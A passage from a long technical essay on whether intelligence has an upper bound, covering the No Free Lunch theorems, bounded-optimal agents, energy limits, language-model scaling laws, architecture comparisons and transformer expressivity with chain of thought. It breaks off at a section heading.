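Solomonoff's method assumes that simple explanations are more likely, whereas the No Free Lunch theorem describes what happens without that assumption. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) states the version for learning from labelled examples. If every possible rule connecting inputs to labels is equally likely, then any two learning algorithms given the same training examples have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set. This holds for common measures of error, such as the number of wrong labels.

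For example, suppose a trained learner has to label three new photos "cat" or "dog". There are eight possible sets of correct labels. Whatever the learner answers, it gets all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three, one right in three and none right in one. Its average over the eight cases is 1.5 correct labels, the same as if it had flipped a coin for each photo. More generally, as *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) explains, each algorithm makes a given amount of error in exactly as many possible situations as any other.

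A related theorem covers the search for the best option among many, such as the highest point in a landscape. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of equally likely problems, all search methods do equally well on average if and only if shuffling the values within any problem always produces another problem in the set. Real landscapes fail this condition. Shuffling the altitudes of the Alps would put sea-level points next to summits, which doesn't happen in real mountain ranges. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people meet in practice are also unlikely to satisfy the condition.

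Towell uses the theorem against Chollet's ball, writing that the theorem "guarantees it is flat in dimensions evolution did not test". But the theorem implies only that human learning must do worse than chance on some problems to make up for those on which it does better, and the problems it does worse on may be ones that nobody ever meets. Most possible problems have no pattern. For example, fewer than one string of digits in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. Humans could do worse than chance only on such patternless problems, where failure does no harm.

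If the theorem counted against humans, it would also count equally against any machine meant to replace them. Towell gives AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a superior design. Averaged over all possible problems, AlphaFold is no better than random guessing. It succeeds with proteins because they have structure that it can exploit.

The usual reply to the theorem is that the real world has structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share much of this structure and that neural networks are well suited to them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a "free lunch" exists if simpler rules are more likely, but the algorithms that benefit are, like Solomonoff's, computable only in the limit.

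Wolpert replies that such proofs simply assume a particular distribution of problems. Showing that the real distribution is uneven does not show which algorithm suits it. An algorithm's average performance is the average of its scores on each problem, weighted by that problem's probability, so it depends on whether the algorithm scores well on the problems that are likely to occur.

He illustrates this with a scientist who always picks the method that did *worst* on held-out data. By the theorem, this scientist does as well on average as one who picks the best. No real scientist would work that way, which shows how firmly everyone already relies on the world having structure, but it doesn't prove that the world has it.

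Wolpert is right, and his point limits Chollet's argument as well as Towell's. Appealing to structure doesn't show that human brains come close to the best achievable score in the real world.

### The best program for a given machine

These limits ignore computing time. With unlimited time and paper, differences in design would not matter, because a patient clerk could carry out any program by hand. In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment, a man holds a conversation in Chinese this way without understanding a word. An essay from the Foresight Institute estimates that the room would run about a quadrillion times too slowly. It argues that intelligence per computing step must have an upper limit, because otherwise better software alone could bring the room up to conversational speed. The argument is convincing, but it does not establish where the limit is, or any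 limit on what a faster machine could do.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, build the machine into the definition of the best agent. They separate an agent's program from its architecture, the device that runs the program one time step at a time. A *perfectly rational* agent does the best of all conceivable agents. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program that its architecture can run:

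best program = the program *p* with the highest *V*(*p*, *M*, *E*)

Here *M* is the architecture, *E* is the set of environments with their probabilities, and *V* is the expected score. With *E* fixed, the best program's score is the design-relative bound *B*(*M*).

In tournament chess, a perfectly rational player would choose the best move instantly. A program that searches every line to the end would eventually find a best move, but it would run out of time and lose. An ordinary computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected tournament results on that computer. Nobody knows which one, but no software has better expected results on the same machine against the same opponents.

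A worked case in the paper makes the dependence on design concrete. An agent has three procedures for making a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent then gives the best answer it has finished. It can run several procedures one after another, but each starts from scratch. The best possible expected score turns out to be 0.25. One way to reach it is to run the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one:

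0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between the second and seventh seconds, when only the weak answer is ready, and a 30% chance of falling later.

Now change the design so that each procedure can continue from the stored work of the one before. If the answers are then ready after 2, 5 and 7 seconds in a single run, the expected score is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37

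The processor is no faster and the agent knows nothing more about the deadline, but the bound has risen by almost half. (This variation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the procedures can build on each other without loss.)

Programs can also improve without reaching the bound of their machine. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. It could choose from 40 neural networks, which took between 1 and 40 seconds each. At the best letter rate, running a well-chosen sequence of networks did about 7% better than running the best single network. This gain took no extra computing power, so it brought the program closer to the bound without raising the bound.

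Faster hardware can sometimes make up for a poor choice of program. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that suits any deadline, known or unknown. In their example, this program on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as the best program designed for a particular deadline. If two designs differ only by a constant factor like this, faster hardware soon makes up the difference. A critic of Chollet would want a design whose advantage keeps growing as problems get harder.

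### What a system can represent

For Russell and Subramanian, the machine limits which programs run in time. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, is more concerned with what a system can represent. He takes Leike and Hutter's result as a sign that it is generally a mistake to ask how intelligent a program is on its own, because software does nothing until hardware interprets it.

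Bennett describes a system by its *abstraction layer*, the set of statements about the world that the system can detect as true or make true. A thermostat's layer might include "below 20 degrees" and "heater on" but nothing about whether anyone is at home. No number of examples will teach this thermostat to heat the house only when people are in.

Within a given layer, learning means choosing a rule that fits the examples and hoping it also fits later cases. Bennett argues for the "weakest" rule, the one no more specific than necessary. Suppose a dog has earned treats by sitting at a whistle, always on a Monday. "Sitting at a whistle" covers more situations than "sitting at a whistle on a Monday", so it is the weaker rule. Bennett claims, based on his earlier proofs, that no other way of choosing rules learns from fewer examples *within a fixed layer*.

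This gives a bound for each layer. A richer vocabulary may allow weaker rules that still fit, which would raise the bound. Bennett also derives an overall bound by choosing the layer and the rule together. A system is certain to reach it only if its vocabulary contains every possible statement. Nobody can build such a system in practice, and he adds that a very large vocabulary might make tasks too hard to compute. He concludes that advanced AI will be "safer, but more limited" than others have assumed.

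His proof assumes that all tasks in a layer are equally likely because the environment favors no goal over another. Wolpert's objection applies here too, because equal likelihood is itself an assumption about which problems occur. If real tasks cluster, a learner that expects the clusters could do better than one that always picks the weakest rule. The dependence on the layer holds without this assumption, since the thermostat cannot learn about people whatever the distribution of tasks.

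Bennett's account also leaves room for Chollet's view. Bennett notes that beyond a certain point a larger vocabulary stops producing better rules for a given task. One could argue that human language and mathematics have already passed that point for most tasks that matter, though Bennett gives no evidence either way.

### Energy

Physics may provide a bound that applies to every design. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *k*·*T*·ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one watt allows at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second.

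Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, turns this into a limit on intelligence per watt. He measures intelligence as a weighted score over a list of tasks. For a system that runs for a time *τ*, the limit is

power / intelligence ≥ (*k*·*T*·ln 2 · *F*) / (*α* · *τ*)

*F* is the hardware's overhead, which equals 1 for a perfect machine. *α* is the most intelligence the system can get from each irreversible operation, which is a step that destroys information about the earlier state, such as erasing a bit.

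The derivation has to assume that intelligence is at most *α* times the number of irreversible operations. This doesn't follow from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information but doesn't determine how much information a clever thought must erase. In principle, a computer can do much of its work reversibly. Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that planning involves merging imagined futures and overwriting memories, which destroys information. He acknowledges that it is unclear how far the approach generalises.

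Even if the assumption holds, the limit depends on the design. A design that got twice as much performance from each erased bit would have twice the *α* and half the minimum power. Perrier writes that once the hardware is perfect, only a higher *α* can bring further gains. An absolute limit would require a maximum *α* over all designs, and nobody has derived one. Without it, the formula also allows a system to become more intelligent by using more power, up to a perfect score on the list of tasks.

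### Which premises give an absolute bound

When the problems, their probabilities, the available evidence and the scoring method are fixed, some way of using the evidence is best, and no amount of memory or speed can improve on it. That best performance is an absolute bound. The ten-question limit is one example. Solomonoff induction comes close to such a bound for a learner who doesn't know the probabilities, though it requires choosing a reference machine.

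Adding a limit on computing makes the best result depend on the machine, as it does for Russell and Subramanian. Limiting what the system can represent has the same effect in Bennett's framework. We can recover an absolute bound by setting a budget of time, energy and materials and asking for the best score any machine could get within it. But this bound rises with the budget, and nobody knows how to calculate it for anything like general intelligence.

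Chollet's formula has no term for computing, so its ceiling is the efficiency of an ideal learner with unlimited computing. People are very far from that ceiling on some problems. For example, the common encryption standard AES uses a 128-bit secret key. Two 16-character blocks of text and their encrypted versions are almost always enough to determine the key, so an ideal learner could work it out from two examples and decode every later message. A person could study a million examples without learning anything useful.

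Chollet could fairly object that no machine anyone can build would do better. But then the standard is the best a feasible machine could do, which depends on the machine's design.

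## How far growth carries one network design

Researchers have measured how language models improve as resources grow and the network architecture stays the same. The resulting formulas, known as scaling laws, describe how returns diminish within one design. Comparing the formulas for two designs shows what a new design adds.

The vertical axis usually shows the *loss*, which measures how badly a network predicts text. If the network gives a probability *p* to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. This is 0 when *p* is 100%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%. An average loss of 1.94 over a long text is as good as always narrowing the next token down to seven equally likely candidates, since e^1.94 is about 7.

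### The Chinchilla formula

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the performance of a language model follows a power law in its size: multiplying the size by a given factor always cuts the loss by about the same percentage. They advised developers with ten times as much computing to make their models 5.5 times larger and train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (weights). They found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, and they fitted this formula to their results:

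*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for limited network size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Both shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow, which leaves *E*, the irreducible loss.

To test their advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the formula gives

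*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

Chinchilla is therefore about 0.25 above the floor. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need about a hundred times the computing and would be 0.12 above the floor. Another hundredfold increase in computing would reduce the distance to 0.06. Each step takes a hundred times as much computing as the last and roughly halves the remaining distance, so this curve behaves like Chollet's ball rather than the logarithm Altman described.

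### What the floor measures

The estimate of the floor has changed since 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI did not have the original measurements, so for their replication, *Chinchilla Scaling*, they estimated 240 of them from the colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The Chinchilla team later confirmed that its search for the original constants had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when the number raised to that power is in the billions.

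| Constants | Floor *E* | Size penalty for Chinchilla | Data penalty for Chinchilla | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| The same, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Epoch AI's re-estimate | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Correcting the curve fit hardly changes Chinchilla's predicted loss, but it reduces the distance between that loss and the floor from 0.25 to 0.16. This cuts the apparent room for improvement by more than a third.

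*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that changing the form of the equation, the training setup or the fitting method can significantly change the results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the models used to fit it. Estimating *E* requires the furthest extrapolation, to infinite model size and infinite data.

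Hoffmann and colleagues interpret *E* as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal predictor. Even an exact value of *E* would therefore not be a maximum of intelligence. For example, no improvement in a network will let it reliably guess next week's lottery numbers from the first half of a sentence announcing them. *E* also depends on the kind of text and on how it is cut into tokens, so a collection full of lottery results would have a high *E* regardless of how intelligent its readers were.

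Reaching the floor might also take abilities far beyond human ones. Suppose a newspaper prints a sudoku on one page and its solution on the next. The puzzle fully determines the solution, so the solution adds nothing to the entropy, and an ideal predictor would have to solve the sudoku to predict it. Similarly, if a table listed very large numbers followed by their prime factors, a network at the true floor could work out the factors, which nobody knows how to calculate quickly.

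A small difference in loss can also mean a large difference in ability, because loss is averaged equally over all tokens and most tokens are easy or unimportant. For example, suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem. Raising the probability a network gives the right answer from 1% to 90% lowers its loss on those tokens by 4.5 but its average loss by only 0.0045.

Gopher, Chinchilla's predecessor, used the same computing budget for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for that split, only about 3% above Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. On BIG-bench, a collection of 62 varied tasks, they scored 54.4% and 65.1%. The comparison is imperfect because the team also changed the training algorithm and the mix of data. Still, both models are transformers with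 nearly the same architecture, and a better use of the budget clearly improved the scores with a seemingly trivial change in loss.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

A new network design can improve on an old one in two ways. It can *shift* the curve, reaching every level of loss with the same fraction of the computing, say half. Or it can change the curve's *slope*, with a larger exponent that makes its advantage grow with the budget. If we subtract the floor from the loss and plot the result against computing on logarithmic scales, a shift gives two parallel lines and a change of slope gives two lines that spread apart.

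*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the first large study of the question, found that changing a network's design shifted its loss but did not change how quickly the loss fell as training data grew. The researchers used roughly 50 years of processor time at Baidu to train networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For predicting words, they compared long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), then the standard recurrent design, with recurrent highway networks, which do several steps of processing on each word. The loss of both fell in proportion to *D*^−0.066, where *D* is the amount of training data, so ten times the data cut it by about 14% in either design. Two quite different speech recognisers also shared an exponent of about −0.30.

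Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found anything that affects the exponent. They suspected that it depends on the problem or the data, and later theory gave a possible reason. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) describes a toy model in which the *k*th most common item in the data has a frequency proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1). The error then falls as the amount of data raised to the power −*α*/(1 + *α*). This exponent depends on how quickly items become rare and has no term for the learner's design. The paper calls the toy model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning and leaves open whether the relation holds beyond it.

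The language experiments of 2017 also tested a narrow range of designs. Both were recurrent, and the transformer had only just appeared. The results may show only that similar designs have the same slope.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of published models and estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less computing in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

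They began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the modern components gave small gains. A better way to keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.87, a better training algorithm by 1.67, and a better way of marking word positions by 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made a difference of less than 5%.

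The gains did not multiply, either. Multiplying the individually measured gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, gives a factor of 21.7, but a modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates the modern engine's contribution. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokens and other changes, the total factor was about 76, far below 22,000.

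They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and tuned the size of the training steps separately for each. With *C* for the number of arithmetic operations in training and an assumed floor of 1.9, the best results followed these curves:

Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 / *C*^0.093

LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 / *C*^0.067

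The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The slopes differ, and the two exponents imply that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's budget, so it nearly doubles each time that budget increases tenfold.

A transformer with four later improvements removed, to resemble the 2017 original, had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. In these experiments, improvements to the transformer mostly shifted the curve, while the move from LSTMs to transformers changed its slope.

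Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical large budget in 2023, and estimate that a transformer would match an LSTM with 352 times less computing. They estimate that all the improvements together reduce the computing needed by a factor of 3,360. Because such factors multiply, they compare them by their logarithms, and the change of design accounts for ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%, of the gain. Another 16% comes from following Hoffmann's advice on model size and data instead of Kaplan's, which uses the same design more efficiently.

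The figure of 352 is uncertain because the budget of 2023 is tens of thousands of times larger than any in the experiments, and small errors in the exponents grow over such a distance. If the true difference between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could be anything from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a budget the team had tested. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The finding that the gap widens within the tested range is better supported than any particular figure for 2023. When the team varied the difference between the exponents, the change of design and the better division between size and data together still accounted for most of the gain, but the share due to the design alone is less certain.

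In 2017, Hestness and colleagues expected that developers could compare designs on small datasets, because the better design would keep the same proportional lead as the data grew. That doesn't hold if the designs' curves have different slopes. If the two fitted curves are extended to smaller amounts of computation, they cross at around 10^13 operations, and below that point the LSTM would look like the better design. A developer with a small budget could therefore discard a design that would have performed better at larger scale.

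### Newer designs against transformers

Recent comparisons show that bringing recurrence back helps, which counts against the view that transformers won because they abandoned it. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modernised LSTM, which is a recurrent network, has a lower loss than a transformer for the same amount of computation. The suggested explanation is that a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, while a recurrent network only updates its running summary, so the same computing budget allows a larger recurrent network. When models of each design are the best size for their budgets, those of equal size have about the same loss. The LSTM's advantage here therefore comes from needing less computation at a given size, not from getting more out of each parameter.

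In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made one of the most careful comparisons. They took the Olmo 3 transformer and replaced three of every four layers with recurrent ones. They then trained seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, each on five amounts of text. The data and training settings were the same for every design. With the exponents set equal, the data constant *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference too large to put down to chance. The floor and the size constant *A* did not clearly differ. When the researchers let the exponents vary, they found no clear difference in those either, so the hybrid shifted the scaling curve without detectably changing its steepness.

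Because the loss falls slowly as data grows, a 12% reduction in *B* saves a lot of text. With an exponent of 0.22, if nothing else differs, the hybrid needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Merrill and colleagues project that it needs 1.3 times fewer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. That growth in the saving is uncertain because the projection extends the curves far beyond the models used to fit them, and they found no reliable difference in slope.

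They also trained a full hybrid with 7 billion parameters. It matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer. At the end of this first stage of training, the hybrid's loss was 2.14 and the transformer's was 2.17. The hybrid was better at mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but worse at programming (17.1 against 19.6). So a design can have a lower loss and still be worse at something people care about, although further training reversed the result for programming.

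Other comparisons favour new designs but don't establish whether they change the slope. *SMELT* (2026) tests a transformer that passes its data through some of the same layers repeatedly and uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. This transformer had a lower loss than a matched standard model in every combination of size and sparsity tested, up to 54 billion parameters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models which generate text by gradually removing noise have scaling exponents similar to those of ordinary language models. But those exponents describe how to divide a budget between model size and data. An even division is best whether *α* and *β* are both 0.2 or both 0.4, though the loss falls much faster when they are 0.4.

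### Can a new design lower the floor?

Hoffmann and colleagues define *E* as the loss of an ideal predictor, while Merrill and colleagues define it as the loss a model would reach with infinite resources. The two are equal only if the design can learn everything the text has to teach. In the terms used earlier, the ideal predictor's loss, which is the entropy of text, is an absolute bound on prediction, while the loss of an infinitely large transformer is a design-relative bound.

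Merrill and colleagues work out when the two would come apart. In their theory, text consists of many separate tasks, and a design can express some of them exactly but not others. (Theorists have identified some tasks, such as tracking a long series of changes, that transformers probably cannot express.) A network may still learn a task it can't express by storing a large table of common cases. The floor is then

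floor = *L*0 − (1 − *ε*) · *Δ* − *ε* · *Δ*′

*L*0 is the loss on a task before the network learns it, and *ε* is the share of tasks the network cannot express. Learning lowers the loss by *Δ* on a task the network can express and by *Δ*′ on one it can't. With invented values of 5 for *L*0, 3 for *Δ* and 2 for *Δ*′, a design that cannot express a tenth of the tasks has a floor of 5 − 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.1. A design that can express all of them has a floor of 2.0, which the first design cannot reach however much it grows. But if the table eventually works as well as the exact method, *Δ*′ equals *Δ* and the floors are the same. The difference between the designs is then a shift, because the less expressive one only needs more parameters and text to reach the same floor.

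Merrill and colleagues think the second case fits their measurements better, because they found no clear difference in the floor. The theory is also uncertain, because it does not predict their finding that a version of the recurrent layer that theorists consider less expressive scaled about as well as the version they chose.

*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reports mixed results for a different set of hybrids. When only the amount of data grew, the transformer's fitted floor was 1.82, nearly the same as the hybrids', so a transformer with enough data should catch up. When the whole computing budget grew, the transformer had the highest floor of the designs tested, at 0.64. A floor for models of fixed size should be somewhat higher than one for models that can grow, but the gap between 1.82 and 0.64 is wide enough to suggest that the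 fits determine the floor only loosely. Changing the rules for setting up and scaling a network's weights also lowered the fitted floor on the same text, so these floors cannot simply be the entropy of text.

### What a shift or a steeper slope implies

A shift like the hybrid's raises conversion efficiency. If the old design needs 1.8 times as much text to reach the same skill, the new one has a smaller experience term in Chollet's formula and therefore a higher score. But the old design can still reach that skill with the extra text. Chollet can regard such gains as further polishing of the ball, and they give his critics little reason to expect abilities that the old design could never reach.

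A steeper slope is harder to dismiss, because the extra computing needed to catch up keeps growing. By the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in a transformer's computing requires about a 24-fold increase in an LSTM's to keep pace. A constant factor in hardware speed cannot make up for this. Gundlach and colleagues gave every model about 40 tokens per parameter, so a network that needs 29 times as much computing also needs roughly five times as much text to learn from. With any amount of computing people can afford, the transformer has a higher limit than the LSTM, and the gap widens as computing increases.

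This gives the critics only limited support. If both designs have the same floor, an LSTM with unlimited resources would predict text just as well as a transformer. And a steep slope helps only those who can buy the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Even a sudden improvement in designs, perhaps made by AI systems doing the research themselves, would then have a limited effect until someone built the data centres.

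Only a lower floor would show that a new design can learn from text what the old one cannot learn at any size. Scaling laws are poorly suited to finding one. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a task, and the old design gives the right answer a 1% chance where the new one gives it 90%. The floors then differ by 0.0045. Epoch AI's estimate of the floor, *E*, has a standard error of 0.03, about seven times that difference. Researchers therefore have to test for such a task directly.

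## Memory: what changes when a system can keep its intermediate results

Scaling laws can fail to capture tasks like following a coin under shuffled cups. A performer puts the coin under one of five cups, then swaps the cups two at a time. A spectator only has to remember the coin's position and update it after each swap. Yet most theorists believe that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for shuffles of every length, whatever its weights, if it has to answer in one pass without writing down intermediate results.

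### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A system limited to this class works like an office with a fixed number of rounds. The input is a row of slips marked yes or no. In each round, every clerk looks at any slips she likes, counts the yeses or the noes, and writes a new slip, marked yes if the count reached her quota and no otherwise. For longer inputs the office can hire more clerks, as long as their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, but it cannot add rounds. TC0 contains the problems such an office can solve at every input length.

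For example, suppose each slip records whether someone pressed a lamp's switch during a given second. To find out whether the lamp ends up on, first-round clerks report whether there was at least one press, at least two, and so on. Later clerks can tell from these reports whether the total is odd. A longer recording takes more clerks but no more rounds.

A transformer resembles this office because each layer processes all positions of the text at once, and the number of layers is the same for every text. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network gain only a few digits as the text gets longer. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to networks whose numbers are far more precise than those in any practical system.

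Cups are harder than lamps. Say the coin starts at position 1, and the performer swaps positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 5. The coin moves to 3, moves to 5, stays there and ends at 2. Following it this way takes one step per swap, but the office can save time by combining neighbouring swaps. The first two swaps together send whatever was at 1 to 5, and the last two send whatever was at 5 to 2, so the coin goes from 1 to 2. Combining in pairs takes two stages for four swaps, ten for 1,024 and twenty for about a million. Each doubling of the shuffle adds a stage, so this method doesn't fit in TC0, where the number of stages must stay fixed however long the shuffle is.

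The lamp's state depended only on the number of presses, but a coin's position under the cups also depends on the order of the swaps. Swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes a coin from 1 to 3, but the same swaps in reverse order take it to 2. Even though order matters, mathematicians know how to track four cups in a fixed number of rounds. Nobody knows how to do this for five. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1, and that the other tracking problems in NC1 can be converted into it. A way to track five cups in a fixed number of rounds would therefore work for all of those problems. Most theorists think NC1 is larger than TC0, but they haven't proved it.

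The street performer's cup problem also appears in chess and computer code. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that a network able to follow every chess game from a list of moves, each given as a starting square and a target square, could also track five cups. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses a version written as code, in which a model has to work out the final value of each of five variables.

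The limit is less restrictive in practice. If each stage of pairing took two layers, a forty-layer network could track a million swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their result applies to exact solutions on long inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when inputs are short.

Training may still fail to find the method. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on a close relative of the cup problem, with 60 possible rearrangements instead of 120, and recorded how many layers each design needed to exceed 90% accuracy. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary, handled every length tested with a single layer. But transformers also needed extra layers for another problem, one that TC0 circuits can solve. Either transformers can't do everything in TC0, or training doesn't find the shallow solution,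 so the theory explains only part of the result.

A running summary doesn't always help, either. S4 and Mamba, two "state-space" designs, carry one forward but update it by rules simple enough to compute in parallel. The same team proved that both stay within TC0, and both needed more layers for longer sequences, as transformers did. When the team changed S4 so that each new item could control the whole update, one layer was enough.

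Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this is a general trade-off. Developers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because a computer can work on all positions at once, and any design that allows this probably has a similar limit. They add that the limit might help a network learn by ruling out some wrong solutions.

### Writing the results down

A transformer can also solve the cup problem the spectator's way, by writing the coin's position after every swap. Each time, it finds the last position it wrote and the next swap in the input, then works out where the coin goes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that suitable weights exist for this and for any other problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve. For an input of *n* symbols, the network writes *n* + 1 steps.

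They also worked out what shorter and longer chains of thought add.

| Steps written for an input of length *n* | Steps if *n* = 1,000 | What the network can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | 10 | Little more, and no known example where the steps help |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Tracking five cups, and anything else that takes a fixed number of internal states |
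| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route through one-way streets connects two places |
| Any fixed power of *n* | | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of *n* |

The step counts leave out constant factors. The gains in the middle rows depend on unproven but widely accepted conjectures, such as that NC1 is larger than TC0.

Chain of thought gives a network both more computation and more memory. We can separate the two by imagining a network that writes a thousand dots instead of a thousand positions. This network does far more arithmetic than one that answers at once, but the dots are all the same, so a computer could process them at the same time, and by the 2022 proof the calculation stays within TC0. Extra steps help here only if later steps can use the results of earlier ones.

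These results describe idealised transformers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, each position divides its attention equally among the best matches and ignores the rest, whereas a real transformer spreads some attention over everything. The constructions also forbid a position from attending to itself, and they let the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in range act on selected parts of them. The upper limits in the table hold without these changes. The abilities are less certain for ordinary models, and the proofs don't show that training would find the right weights.

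Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, removed some of the idealisation. Their transformers use ordinary attention and round their internal numbers, as practical models do, but must be slightly deeper and wider for longer texts, in proportion to the logarithm of the length. They calculate that a standard 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

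Transformers can solve more problems as their chains of thought get longer. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for any reasonable budget of at least *n* steps, raising the budget to a power slightly above 1 lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. For example, they can solve some problems with *n*^1.01 steps that they cannot solve with any fixed multiple of *n* steps.

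The proof first establishes a wide gap, between *n* and *n*^9 steps. A transformer can imitate a conventional computer step for step, and a conventional computer can imitate a transformer with some slowdown. Computer scientists have long known that conventional computers can solve more problems when given more time, so transformers with *n*^9 steps must be able to solve more than transformers with *n*. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues pad the inputs with meaningless filler, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. They use this to show that if *n*^1.5 steps were no better than *n*, then *n*^2 would be no better than *n*^1.5, and so on up to *n*^9, which would contradict the first result. Their theorem doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture about TC0, though it assumes an idealised transformer.

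This makes design harder to separate from resources, because a network that can reread its own output can also solve more problems just by writing more.

Theorists know little about how many steps particular problems require. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reviews the few known results. For one idealised kind of attention, in which each position reads from only one earlier position, multiplication and the lamp problem both require a number of steps at least proportional to the input's length. The clerks needed only a few rounds for the lamp because they could count many slips at once, so the minimum depends heavily on the idealisation. The paper also cites a finding that longer chains correlate with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions. This may only be because models write more when a question is hard.

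*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought within TC0. With unlimited chain of thought, transformers can run any program that a computer can, so a new design can only help them solve the same problems faster.

### What training finds

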